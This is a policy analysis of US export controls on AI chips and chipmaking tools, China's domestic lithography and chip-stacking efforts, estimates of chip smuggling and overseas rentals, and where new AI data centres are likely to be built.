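China has begun to make immersion DUV lithography machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company, Aishengna, has delivered its first five, and that chipmakers are testing them for 28-nanometre production. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a move towards limited commercial use.

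Planned Chinese production is still tiny. James gives a target of five machines a year, against about 130 from ASML. Low and colleagues report that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. At five a year, Chinese toolmakers would need 36 years to supply that many.

A machine that can print 28-nanometre chips can't necessarily print 7-nanometre ones, because the repeated exposures that SMIC uses for its finest patterns have to line up to within a few nanometres. IFP notes that TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018, 15 years after ASML sold its first commercial immersion machine. China would probably need less time, because ASML spent part of those years waiting for chipmakers to need finer patterns. Low and colleagues suggest that Chinese DUV machines will be able to make 7-nanometre chips on a large scale in the mid-2030s.

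Some of the Chinese machines also depend on foreign parts. The flagship machine that Stanciuc describes uses Zeiss lenses of a kind that the German optics company sells only to ASML. If that supply is cut off, China will need its own optics industry too.

China is further ahead in etching and depositing thin films, which carve and build up a chip, than in lithography, which first marks out the pattern. Even Chinese state media don't claim equal progress in lithography. In the Global Times, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes two analysts who could easily both be right. One expects a prolonged halt in Nvidia shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips, and the other says that the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

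### Huawei's stacked logic

Huawei hopes to get past the limits of SMIC's lithography with a technique it calls LogicFolding, in which engineers split a circuit between two dies, stack them and fuse their copper contacts directly. This fusing, known as hybrid bonding, allows far more connections than solder does. Signals that used to cross a die can take a short vertical path instead.

Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first. Epoch AI reports that Huawei credits its 2026 phone chip with 54% more transistors per square millimetre, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak speed. The first Ascend chip with stacked logic should follow in 2030. By 2031, Huawei wants two layers made on a 5-nanometre-class process to match the density of a single-layer 1.4-nanometre chip, although the single-layer chip would still use less power, cost less and have a better yield.

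Yield is a serious problem because both layers have to work. If SMIC bonds whole wafers together, good dies will often land on bad ones. The table uses the defect rate assumed in the earlier yield estimates, about 0.26 per square centimetre, and excludes damage during bonding.

| Die | One layer works | Both layers work | Stacks from two wafers, bonded whole | Stacks from two wafers, good dies sorted first |
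|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 253 | 361 |
| Ascend 950 die, about 400 mm² | 35% | 12% | 22 | 62 |
| Near the size limit, 800 mm² | 12% | 1.6% | 1 | 11 |

Sorting the dies first avoids most of the loss, but placing them one at a time is slower and makes precise alignment harder. Epoch AI believes that LogicFolding depends most on machines that bond whole wafers. Heat is also a problem, because an Ascend chip gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip, and heat from the lower layer is hard to remove.

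Even if all this works, stacking won't reduce the amount of silicon needed, because a two-layer chip gets its extra transistors from a second piece of silicon that SMIC also has to make. LogicFolding could therefore make each Ascend chip much more powerful while adding far less to the total compute that China gets from its wafers. It would still save power and increase speed. Huawei also hopes to stack memory directly on logic. Memory now connects along the edges of the die, and doubling a die's width quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges. Connecting memory across the whole face would relieve this bottleneck, which gets worse as dies grow.

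Nvidia also plans to stack logic, and to do so earlier. Its Feynman chips, expected in 2028, should have two layers made on a 1.6-nanometre-class process, with more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. SMIC's best process for Ascend chips will then fit about 137 million in a single layer.

The controls do little to stop Huawei from taking the first step, because they leave out most bonding machines. Epoch AI finds that China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. The controls on tools for making vertical connections would hinder Huawei only at three or more layers. Washington could try to restrict bonding machines too, but the leading makers are Dutch and Austrian.

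### What the MATCH Act would change

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would close the main gap in the lithography controls, ASML's continuing sales of the NXT:1980 to China. The bill would ban exports of all ASML immersion DUV machines to China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). It would also restrict support for machines already there and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules, EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports.

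The limits on support might matter more than the sales ban. Lithography machines need spare parts, software and regular adjustment by specialists. A ban on new machines only stops SMIC and CXMT from expanding, whereas a ban on servicing could slowly reduce what they already produce. How fast that happened would depend on how many spare parts Chinese factories have stockpiled and how well their own engineers can maintain the machines.

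The bill would also strengthen part of the critics' argument. Toolmakers learn by working for years with a chipmaker that uses their machines in production, and Chinese chipmakers have had good reason to prefer ASML's. If SMIC could no longer buy or maintain ASML's machines, it would have to help Chinese toolmakers improve theirs. Huawei is already pushing SMIC to do this, though, so the ban might bring Chinese DUV machines forward by only a year or two. If Chinese machines are ready around the mid-2030s, as Low and colleagues expect, China would first have many years of lower output. That trade-off looks favourable to America, but it would look much worse if the machines were ready by 2030, as Patel expects.

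The United States needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation because ASML is Dutch, and Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron, which the bill could also affect, are Japanese. It has ways to force that cooperation, since ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in California and American rules can apply to foreign machines that contain American parts or technology. But the Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, and Dutch officials would check shipments and the work of ASML's engineers. A company that expects more American bans also has a reason to replace its American parts, which would weaken American control over its later machines.

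The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. In *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with its own reasons to publicise the quarrel, quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling the bill "extremely unwise". The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected. The Dutch have a large commercial interest in ASML's Chinese sales, but they also object to the United States deciding by law what Dutch companies may export.

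It is unclear whether the bill will pass soon. On 5 December Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought it would probably pass by the end of the year. Three days later IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered it too broad and thought it might be left out of the annual defence bill and delayed until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was on the way to Washington to argue against it.

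### Earlier attempts to deny technology

In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade of China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2016 China took first place again with Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China. The US never lifted the ban and has since extended it to more Chinese supercomputing centres. People who think that controls defeat themselves often cite this case, which involves the same kind of product, but Chinese engineers had been developing the Sunway processors for years before the ban. The machine also needed only about 41,000 of them, and they didn't have to be made on the most advanced process. Huawei has to make well over a million competitive chips a year, and China finds manufacturing on that scale difficult.

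The American satellite rules are a better example of controls that hurt the country imposing them. After two American companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons in March 1999. Foreign buyers then needed an arms licence for a satellite with even minor American parts. A European manufacturer responded by building satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several. American manufacturers lost market share, though the rules were not the only cause. Congress relented in a law signed in January 2013, and most commercial satellites came off the weapons list in late 2014, but the ban on sending them to China stayed.

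The satellite rules failed commercially because other countries could build good satellites and had not agreed to the American restrictions. AI chips are different for now, since no foreign company outside China offers a close substitute for Nvidia's best chips. Chipmaking tools are more like satellites, because if Japan doesn't match an American ban, Tokyo Electron can take business that Applied Materials and Lam Research have to give up.

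The longest case is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the communist countries from 1950 until March 1994. The Soviet Union responded partly by copying IBM designs, which became the basis of its main family of computers from the late 1960s. It never caught up, and copying tied its engineers to designs that were already several years old. Some restricted technology also got through. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally supplied milling equipment that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers.

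CoCom shows that a coalition can hold back a large, determined country for decades in a technology that changes quickly. It ended because the Cold War did, and the Soviet Union was still behind. But CoCom's members had a common military enemy that bought little from them, and they repeatedly relaxed the limits on computers as the technology spread. China is one of the largest customers for chipmaking tools, and its companies compete with one another and sell to the world, unlike Soviet computer factories. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. If China's own EUV machines arrive in 2038, the ban will need to have lasted 19 years, longer than the satellite rules. Allies are already objecting to the next restriction.

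## How American chips still reach Chinese users

China's factories will need years to replace American chips. In the meantime, Chinese companies can buy American chips under a US licence, buy smuggled ones inside China, or rent them in data centres abroad. Licensed sales have received the most political attention but have so far supplied the least compute.

### Licensed sales of the H200

When President Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, he said 25% would go to the US government. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charges the 25% as an import tariff. The chips come from Taiwan and must pass through an American testing laboratory before going to China, and the tariff is due when they reach the United States.

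The other terms are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before the revision, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence for such chips. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4.8 terabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is barely within them, with a TPP of about 20,900, and Nvidia's B200 exceeds both.

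An exporter also has to certify several things:

- It will ship no more of the product to China and Macau than 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sale will not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network.
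- An independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave, although it may test a sample from each batch.

The easier review applies only to chips that go from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still presume denial. The policy therefore favours sending licensed chips to China, where American officials have the least chance of inspecting them.

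The volume cap is tighter than it looks because it applies to each product separately. American buyers have largely moved on to newer chips, so the number of H200s shipped to them is hardly growing, and neither is the number allowed to China. To sell China three million H200s, Nvidia would need to have shipped six million in the United States. Those six million alone would equal more than a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so three million is probably far above the cap.

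Nvidia has delivered very few H200s to China, and they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026. If each H200 sold for $30,000, 1% of $100 billion in revenue would come from about 33,000 chips. Chinese companies already had access to computing power equivalent to roughly 2.7 million H100s.

### What three million H200s would add

The Council on Foreign Relations has used sales of three million H200s as a test case, and the number is still useful for showing what is at stake if Beijing and Washington both relax their limits. The sales would add 3 million H100e, or more than three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate:

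3,000,000 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 3.4

They would also more than double the compute that Chinese companies can use. The gain would be even larger for running trained models, because the H200 has fast memory.

Opponents of the sales add that America would lose compute at the same time. An H200 uses six stacks of scarce high-bandwidth memory. A B200 uses eight stacks of the same kind and is equivalent to 2.27 H100e. The memory in one H200 could therefore have supported:

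(6 ÷ 8) × 2.27 ≈ 1.7 H100e

By this estimate, selling three million H200s to China would leave other buyers with about 5 million fewer H100e. If all those buyers were American, the compute gap between the US and China would shrink by 8 million H100e. The loss would be smaller if Nvidia would otherwise make B300s, which have twice the H200's memory and about 2.5 times its arithmetic speed. Each H200 would then displace only about 1.25 H100e.

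The argument that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers holds only while memory supply is what limits those buyers. If they run out of electricity or finished data centers first, a chip sold to China takes nothing from them. The argument also doesn't apply to H200s that Nvidia has already built and cannot sell elsewhere.

BIS anticipated the problem. Its certificate includes a promise not to delay American orders, but allows for "normal lead times". Nvidia's customers already wait months for chips, so BIS would have to decide how much of that wait is normal. The part of the certificate about capacity mentions only foundries, which make the logic dies. Memory, the scarcer input, is covered only indirectly, by the promise not to delay orders.

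### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the middle estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute. The trade grew from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only two thirds, but many of the later ones were B200s, which are much more powerful.

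Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first counts chips where they leave legal supply chains, using a database of 12 alleged cases drawn from indictments, a plea deal and press investigations. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up nearly 90% of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, which may account for 111,000.

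Epoch AI then lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment, for example, explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, although other passages suggest at least half of the $2.5 billion went there. Epoch AI also raises the total to allow for undetected smuggling.

A simplified version of the calculation counts three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the rest, which gives about 192,000 H100e. It then multiplies that total by 0.8, Epoch AI's middle estimate for the accuracy of the reports, and divides the result by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected.

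| Share detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, which is close to the range in the table. So almost all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud for its middle value of 25%. It expects the authorities to detect chip smuggling more often than some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments.

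The second method starts with the market inside China, where selling controlled American chips is legal and some sellers talk to reporters. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (somewhere between 20 and 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each one sells, usually between about 200 and 12,000 a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own supply. This gives an estimate of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

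The overlap between the two methods' estimates is only slightly reassuring, because ranges this wide were very likely to overlap. Agreement with other researchers also provides limited support, because ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e started from a CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese sellers from the same CNAS work. The three estimates differ mostly over which chips were smuggled.

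The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records of the server trade provides a more independent check. At the prices in the Supermicro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e, that gap would be worth:

3.2 ÷ 2.5 × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100e

This is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's middle estimate, and it comes from only one route. Part of the gap may have innocent causes, such as differences in how the two countries value goods or record their origin, and part may be chips already in the database. But the gap makes the lowest estimates hard to believe, since smugglers presumably used other routes too.

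### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

Megaspeed shows how hard it is to prove that chips have gone missing. According to press reports that Epoch AI relies on, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia took inventory of Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 could be in China, in storage, or in a data centre the inventory missed. Epoch AI's simulation therefore uses zero as the lower bound for the number of diverted chips.

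The New York Times reported that the US Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation involving Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

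A listing needs much less evidence than a conviction. Suppliers now need a licence to send Megaspeed anything covered by US export rules, including parts and software, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. But the listing can't bring back chips that have already left, and it came about a year after the period in which the 50,000 processors went unaccounted for.

The case also raises doubts about how far BIS can rely on sellers to check their customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia. These reports don't show that Nvidia knew of any diversion.

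Two bills introduced in 2025 would make smuggling easier to detect. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants a share of the fines that result from their reports. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to send a chip a message from a computer in a known place and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a computer in Kuala Lumpur takes five milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres away. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. Networks are often slow, so one slow reply proves little, but a chip that never replies quickly would be worth inspecting.

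Better detection would also improve estimates of smuggling. When prosecutors announce a large new case now, it's unclear whether smuggling has grown or authorities have found more of it.

### Why renting chips abroad was legal

Export law developed to control the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge, but a chip rented over a network doesn't move. In January 2009, BIS said in an advisory opinion that computing power supplied over a network was not subject to its regulations. It repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

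A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary had little chance of getting a licence to buy advanced chips, but it could usually rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without a licence. In its May guidance, BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop existing uses that otherwise complied with the rules.

Renting may well be the largest of the three channels, though its size is the least certain. The low estimate for renting is 670,000 H100e, about the same as Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling. A rented cluster also comes with electricity, cooling, networking and technical support, whereas a buyer of smuggled chips has to build the data centre and can't ask Nvidia for repairs.

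### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, regulates the supply of chips to data centres that rent out computing power, but not the rental itself. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the site will provide "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Suppliers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers.

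The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies to a single data centre or to several linked to share work, so an operator cannot stay below it by splitting a large service across linked data centres.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. US export regulations count a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item stays where it is. A Malaysian operator that bought chips for local customers therefore needs a licence before it switches more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS says those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

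A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if suppliers meet the reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

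### What the rule leaves open

BIS will review applications to serve Chinese companies case by case. It presumes refusal when a Chinese company wants to own the chips, but it has not said it will do the same for these applications. Officials could therefore use the rule to end most large rentals or to license most of them. Their approach should become clearer after February, when the first operators need their licences.

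Rentals below the threshold remain free of the new requirement, and 760 H100s are more useful than they sound. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of work by H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. With 760 chips, that would take:

2,800,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours, or about five months

A Chinese developer can still rent enough compute to repeat a leading Chinese training run from two years ago. Leading American developers now use sites more than a thousand times as large, so the rule should limit new frontier models much more than smaller ones. It may also limit inference less than training, because serving users from many small, separate sites is easier than training one model across them.

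Commercial recommender systems, which choose videos, products and advertisements, are exempt at any size. Some of the largest Chinese customers for rented chips run shopping and social media services, so the exemption could cover a lot of compute. The same chips can often train a language model, so an operator would need to monitor its customer's work to know whether the exemption still applied. Operators don't normally monitor customers that closely, and customers have good commercial reasons to object.

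The rule also seems to leave Chinese companies free to rent chips inside the United States. BIS says the rule targets "overseas data centers", and delivering a chip within the United States is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power over remote access. Without such a law, BIS has to rely on its authority over the hardware.

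That authority may face a challenge. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. BIS will also have to enforce a complicated rule that, unusually, it did not draft. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. BIS's threat to withhold future chips will worry a growing cloud company more than one that only wants to keep renting out the chips it already has.

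China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### What each channel does to the American share

A licensed sale moves compute to China by every measure. The world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. Adding three million H200s in China would have lowered the share located in America from 72% to 63%. If each H200 had also left American buyers with 1.7 H100e less, the share would have dropped to about 54%. America would still have kept a majority, but its lead over China would have shrunk much faster than its share. The world's stock has grown a lot since then, so the same sales would now have a smaller effect.

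A chip smuggled into China raises China's share of AI compute, but it lowers the American share only if records had wrongly credited it to the United States or an American owner. If they had placed it in Malaysia, the American share stays the same.

If a Malaysian cloud company buys chips for a data centre at home and rents them to Chinese developers, the American share of compute falls, whether measured by location, ownership or use. If an American cloud company does the same in Malaysia, the American share rises by ownership, even though the users are Chinese. If the American company refused those customers, its share would not change at first, and it could rent the chips to someone else. Over time it might buy fewer chips, which would reduce its share by ownership even as the policy succeeded in limiting Chinese developers.

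The exemption for American companies in the five listed countries could have a large effect on who owns the compute there. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for its next shipment of advanced chips, while an American competitor building in Malaysia doesn't need one if its supplier files the reports. If the American company wins the business, American companies will own more of Malaysia's compute, but the compute will still be in Malaysia.

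## Where new data centres are built outside China

About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and about 10% is in China. If 23 percentage points moved from America to friendly countries, America would have 49%, which is no longer a majority but is still nearly five times China's share. This could happen even if the controls on China worked perfectly, because the American share also depends on where companies build their next data centres.

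A data centre needs electricity, a grid connection, permits and a lot of money. In some countries, its owner also needs an American licence for the chips. Many governments want AI compute within their borders, and some will bargain hard to get it.

### What a year's delay costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, models how these factors affect siting by estimating what the same 100-megawatt data centre would be worth in ten countries. The model assumes that a large cloud company pays for the data centre from its own cash flow, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips and runs it for 12 years, replacing the chips every four. Each chip is busy 70% of the time and earns $10 an hour at first, then less as newer chips come out. Income a year away counts for about 6% less than income today. The results are the average of a case where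 the company waits for a grid connection and one where it runs gas turbines on the site until the connection arrives.

On these assumptions, an American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value it would lose under various changes.

| Change to the American site | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Pays twice as much for electricity | $441 million |
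| Gets no state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| Pays 60% of a 20% tariff on servers | $172 million |
| Has a hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Once full, the site earns nearly $200 million a month. A delay mostly postpones that income, so a lost year costs $543 million rather than the full year's income of about $2.4 billion. Electricity accounts for less than 5% of revenue in the main case, so it matters less than people tend to assume. Cheap land and labour matter even less, since chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of the initial cost and sell for similar prices everywhere.

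The ranking of countries by site value largely follows how fast they build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE comes first, with a site worth 3.5% more than the American one, and Germany comes last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada.

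The finding about delay is more reliable than the ranking of countries. The American timelines draw on about 20 large projects, but the estimate for India's grid relies mainly on two data centres built by one company, and the authors have only moderate-to-low confidence in their figures for countries other than America. A two-month difference between the UAE and the United States could therefore easily be an error. The model also assumes that sites earn the same revenue everywhere, but 5% more revenue would raise a site's value by 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's advantage. Large subsidies can also matter as much as speed. India's 20-year tax holiday could save an eligible site of this size more than $500 million, about what an American site loses from a year's delay.

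Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a company should pay at least double the American price of power to open a year sooner. The consultancy CRA, in *The economics behind data center growth* (2025), also supports paying more, but puts the premium at almost 25%. CRA assumed a capital cost of $12 million per megawatt, which looks too low to include a full set of AI chips, so an idle year would cost the owner less in its estimate.

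Carnegie's list of inputs leaves out export licences. The UAE's advantage is worth about $350 million, and opening six months late costs an American site $353 million. If waiting for a licence held up an Emirati data centre by six months, the delay would roughly cancel that advantage. Washington can therefore influence where companies build by issuing licences slowly, without setting a cap. But a licence that arrives during construction costs nothing, because chips are usually installed last.

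### How four regions compare

The table combines Carnegie's timelines, grid waits mostly from the International Energy Agency, and Morrison Foerster's description of the licence rules after November 2026.

| | United States | Gulf | Europe | Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval to first operation | 24 months | 22 months in the UAE, before the war with Iran | 34 months in Britain, 42 in Germany | No estimate |
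| Wait for the grid | 1–3 years; up to 7 in Northern Virginia | Short, where the state tells its utilities to put AI first | 3–5 years in Spain, up to 10 in the Netherlands | Under 3 years in Malaysia |
| US chip licence | No | Yes | Generally no | Yes in the four main markets, except for American companies |

Europe has easy access to chips and plenty of capital. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main one, and France has announced €109 billion of AI investment. But Europe is slow to build. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "gigafactories", large data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. By the end of that year, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals. France is trying to go faster, and has found 12 sites that already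 have land permits and four others near power stations, where a power connection should be almost immediate.

Power prices have also moved in America's favour. Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI* finds that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised electricity costs in much of Europe and Asia but not in the United States, which produces more gas than it uses and was already exporting as much as its terminals could handle. On Carnegie's figures, this would seldom decide where a company builds, because even a 50% rise in power costs lowers the value of an American site by only $221 million.

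In Southeast Asia, the licence rules now matter more than electricity. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reports that the exemption for American companies could give them an advantage over other data-centre operators in Thailand. The rules may also shrink the market, because Chinese companies rent so much of the region's compute. The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rules to reduce demand at existing and new data centres. Malaysia is considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips.

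A government that hosts AI compute can tax it, inspect it and make its operators follow local privacy law. Its armed forces also don't have to worry that a foreign supplier will cut them off in a crisis. Some users need a nearby data centre for quick responses, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that the delay caused by distance is not yet important for most AI services. They also suggest that a country with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real damage by threatening to shut it off, which is a reason not to treat compute in a friendly country as equivalent to compute in the United States.

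### The Gulf campuses

The largest Gulf project is the UAE–US AI campus near Abu Dhabi, planned at five gigawatts. G42, a state-backed Emirati technology company, leads the consortium building it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI, which plans to operate it with Oracle. Stargate UAE will count as American compute if classified by who uses it, but as foreign if classified by location and as largely foreign if classified by ownership.

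Progress on the UAE–US AI Campus has been slower than the announcements suggested. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. They are not running yet, and Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that built them, is only now beginning to test and start up the equipment, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Abilene had about 100,000 GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, so the two buildings could hold a similar number, or roughly 250,000 H100e. That is three times Huawei's compute at Horinger, but only about 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

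Chip licences also limit how quickly the campus fills. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent, enough for about a third of the finished space. American companies on the campus can bring in chips under their own licences.

Saudi Arabia's main builder is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain plans more than six gigawatts of capacity, says it is on schedule despite the war, and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. That sum would pay for very little of the plan. Humain received the same chip authorisation as G42. Humain's announced customers include xAI, for a site of about 500 megawatts.

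War has become the Gulf's biggest disadvantage. In March 2026 Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, and its military later threatened Stargate UAE by name. Carnegie's main ranking doesn't account for the conflict, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues also tested two war scenarios. For a short war, they added six months to construction, 10% to the cost of everything except computing equipment, and an annual insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment. An Emirati site would then be worth 1.7% less than an American one. For a longer war, they doubled all three additions, which drops the UAE to sixth place, with a site worth 7.8% less than an American one.

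The UAE now plans to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. But Khazna was still preparing the next phase of the original campus in December, so it is unclear how much will move. Separate sites would survive an attack better, but each would need its own power lines and defences, which could slow construction, and speed was the UAE's main attraction.

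Electricity limits the Gulf's share too. Five gigawatts running all year would use:

5 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 TWh

Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus would use a quarter as much power as the UAE does now. Its 44 terawatt-hours a year would equal about 5% of the electricity the six Gulf monarchies generated in 2023, and 1% of what the United States generated.

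### A projection for 2031

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, adds up known and announced data centres to project Europe's compute, measured by the power they draw. In the forecast, Europe's total grows from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031, with more than a third of the later total in France. The world's total grows from about 30 gigawatts to about 370 over the same five years. Europe's share rises from 5% to 8% in 2028, then falls back to a little over 5% by 2031.

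| Share of world AI compute in 2031 | Default projection | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | 257 GW |
| China | 15% | 56 GW |
| Rest of the world | 11% | 41 GW |
| Europe | 5% | 21 GW |

China's 15% would be lower in H100e, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. The estimate for the rest of the world is rougher than the one for Europe. Europe 2031 lists large announced projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil that total almost 24 gigawatts, so the other 17 gigawatts would have to come from smaller sites or from plans that don't yet exist.

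The American figure is what remains after subtracting the other three, so it isn't evidence that America can build that much. If it is right, America has a comfortable majority. Its share would fall to half if about 71 gigawatts were built elsewhere instead, the equivalent of 14 campuses the size of the UAE's. Europe 2031 also describes a scenario in which European governments try much harder and Europe's share reaches 15%. Most of that gain comes from America, whose share falls by about nine points to 60%.

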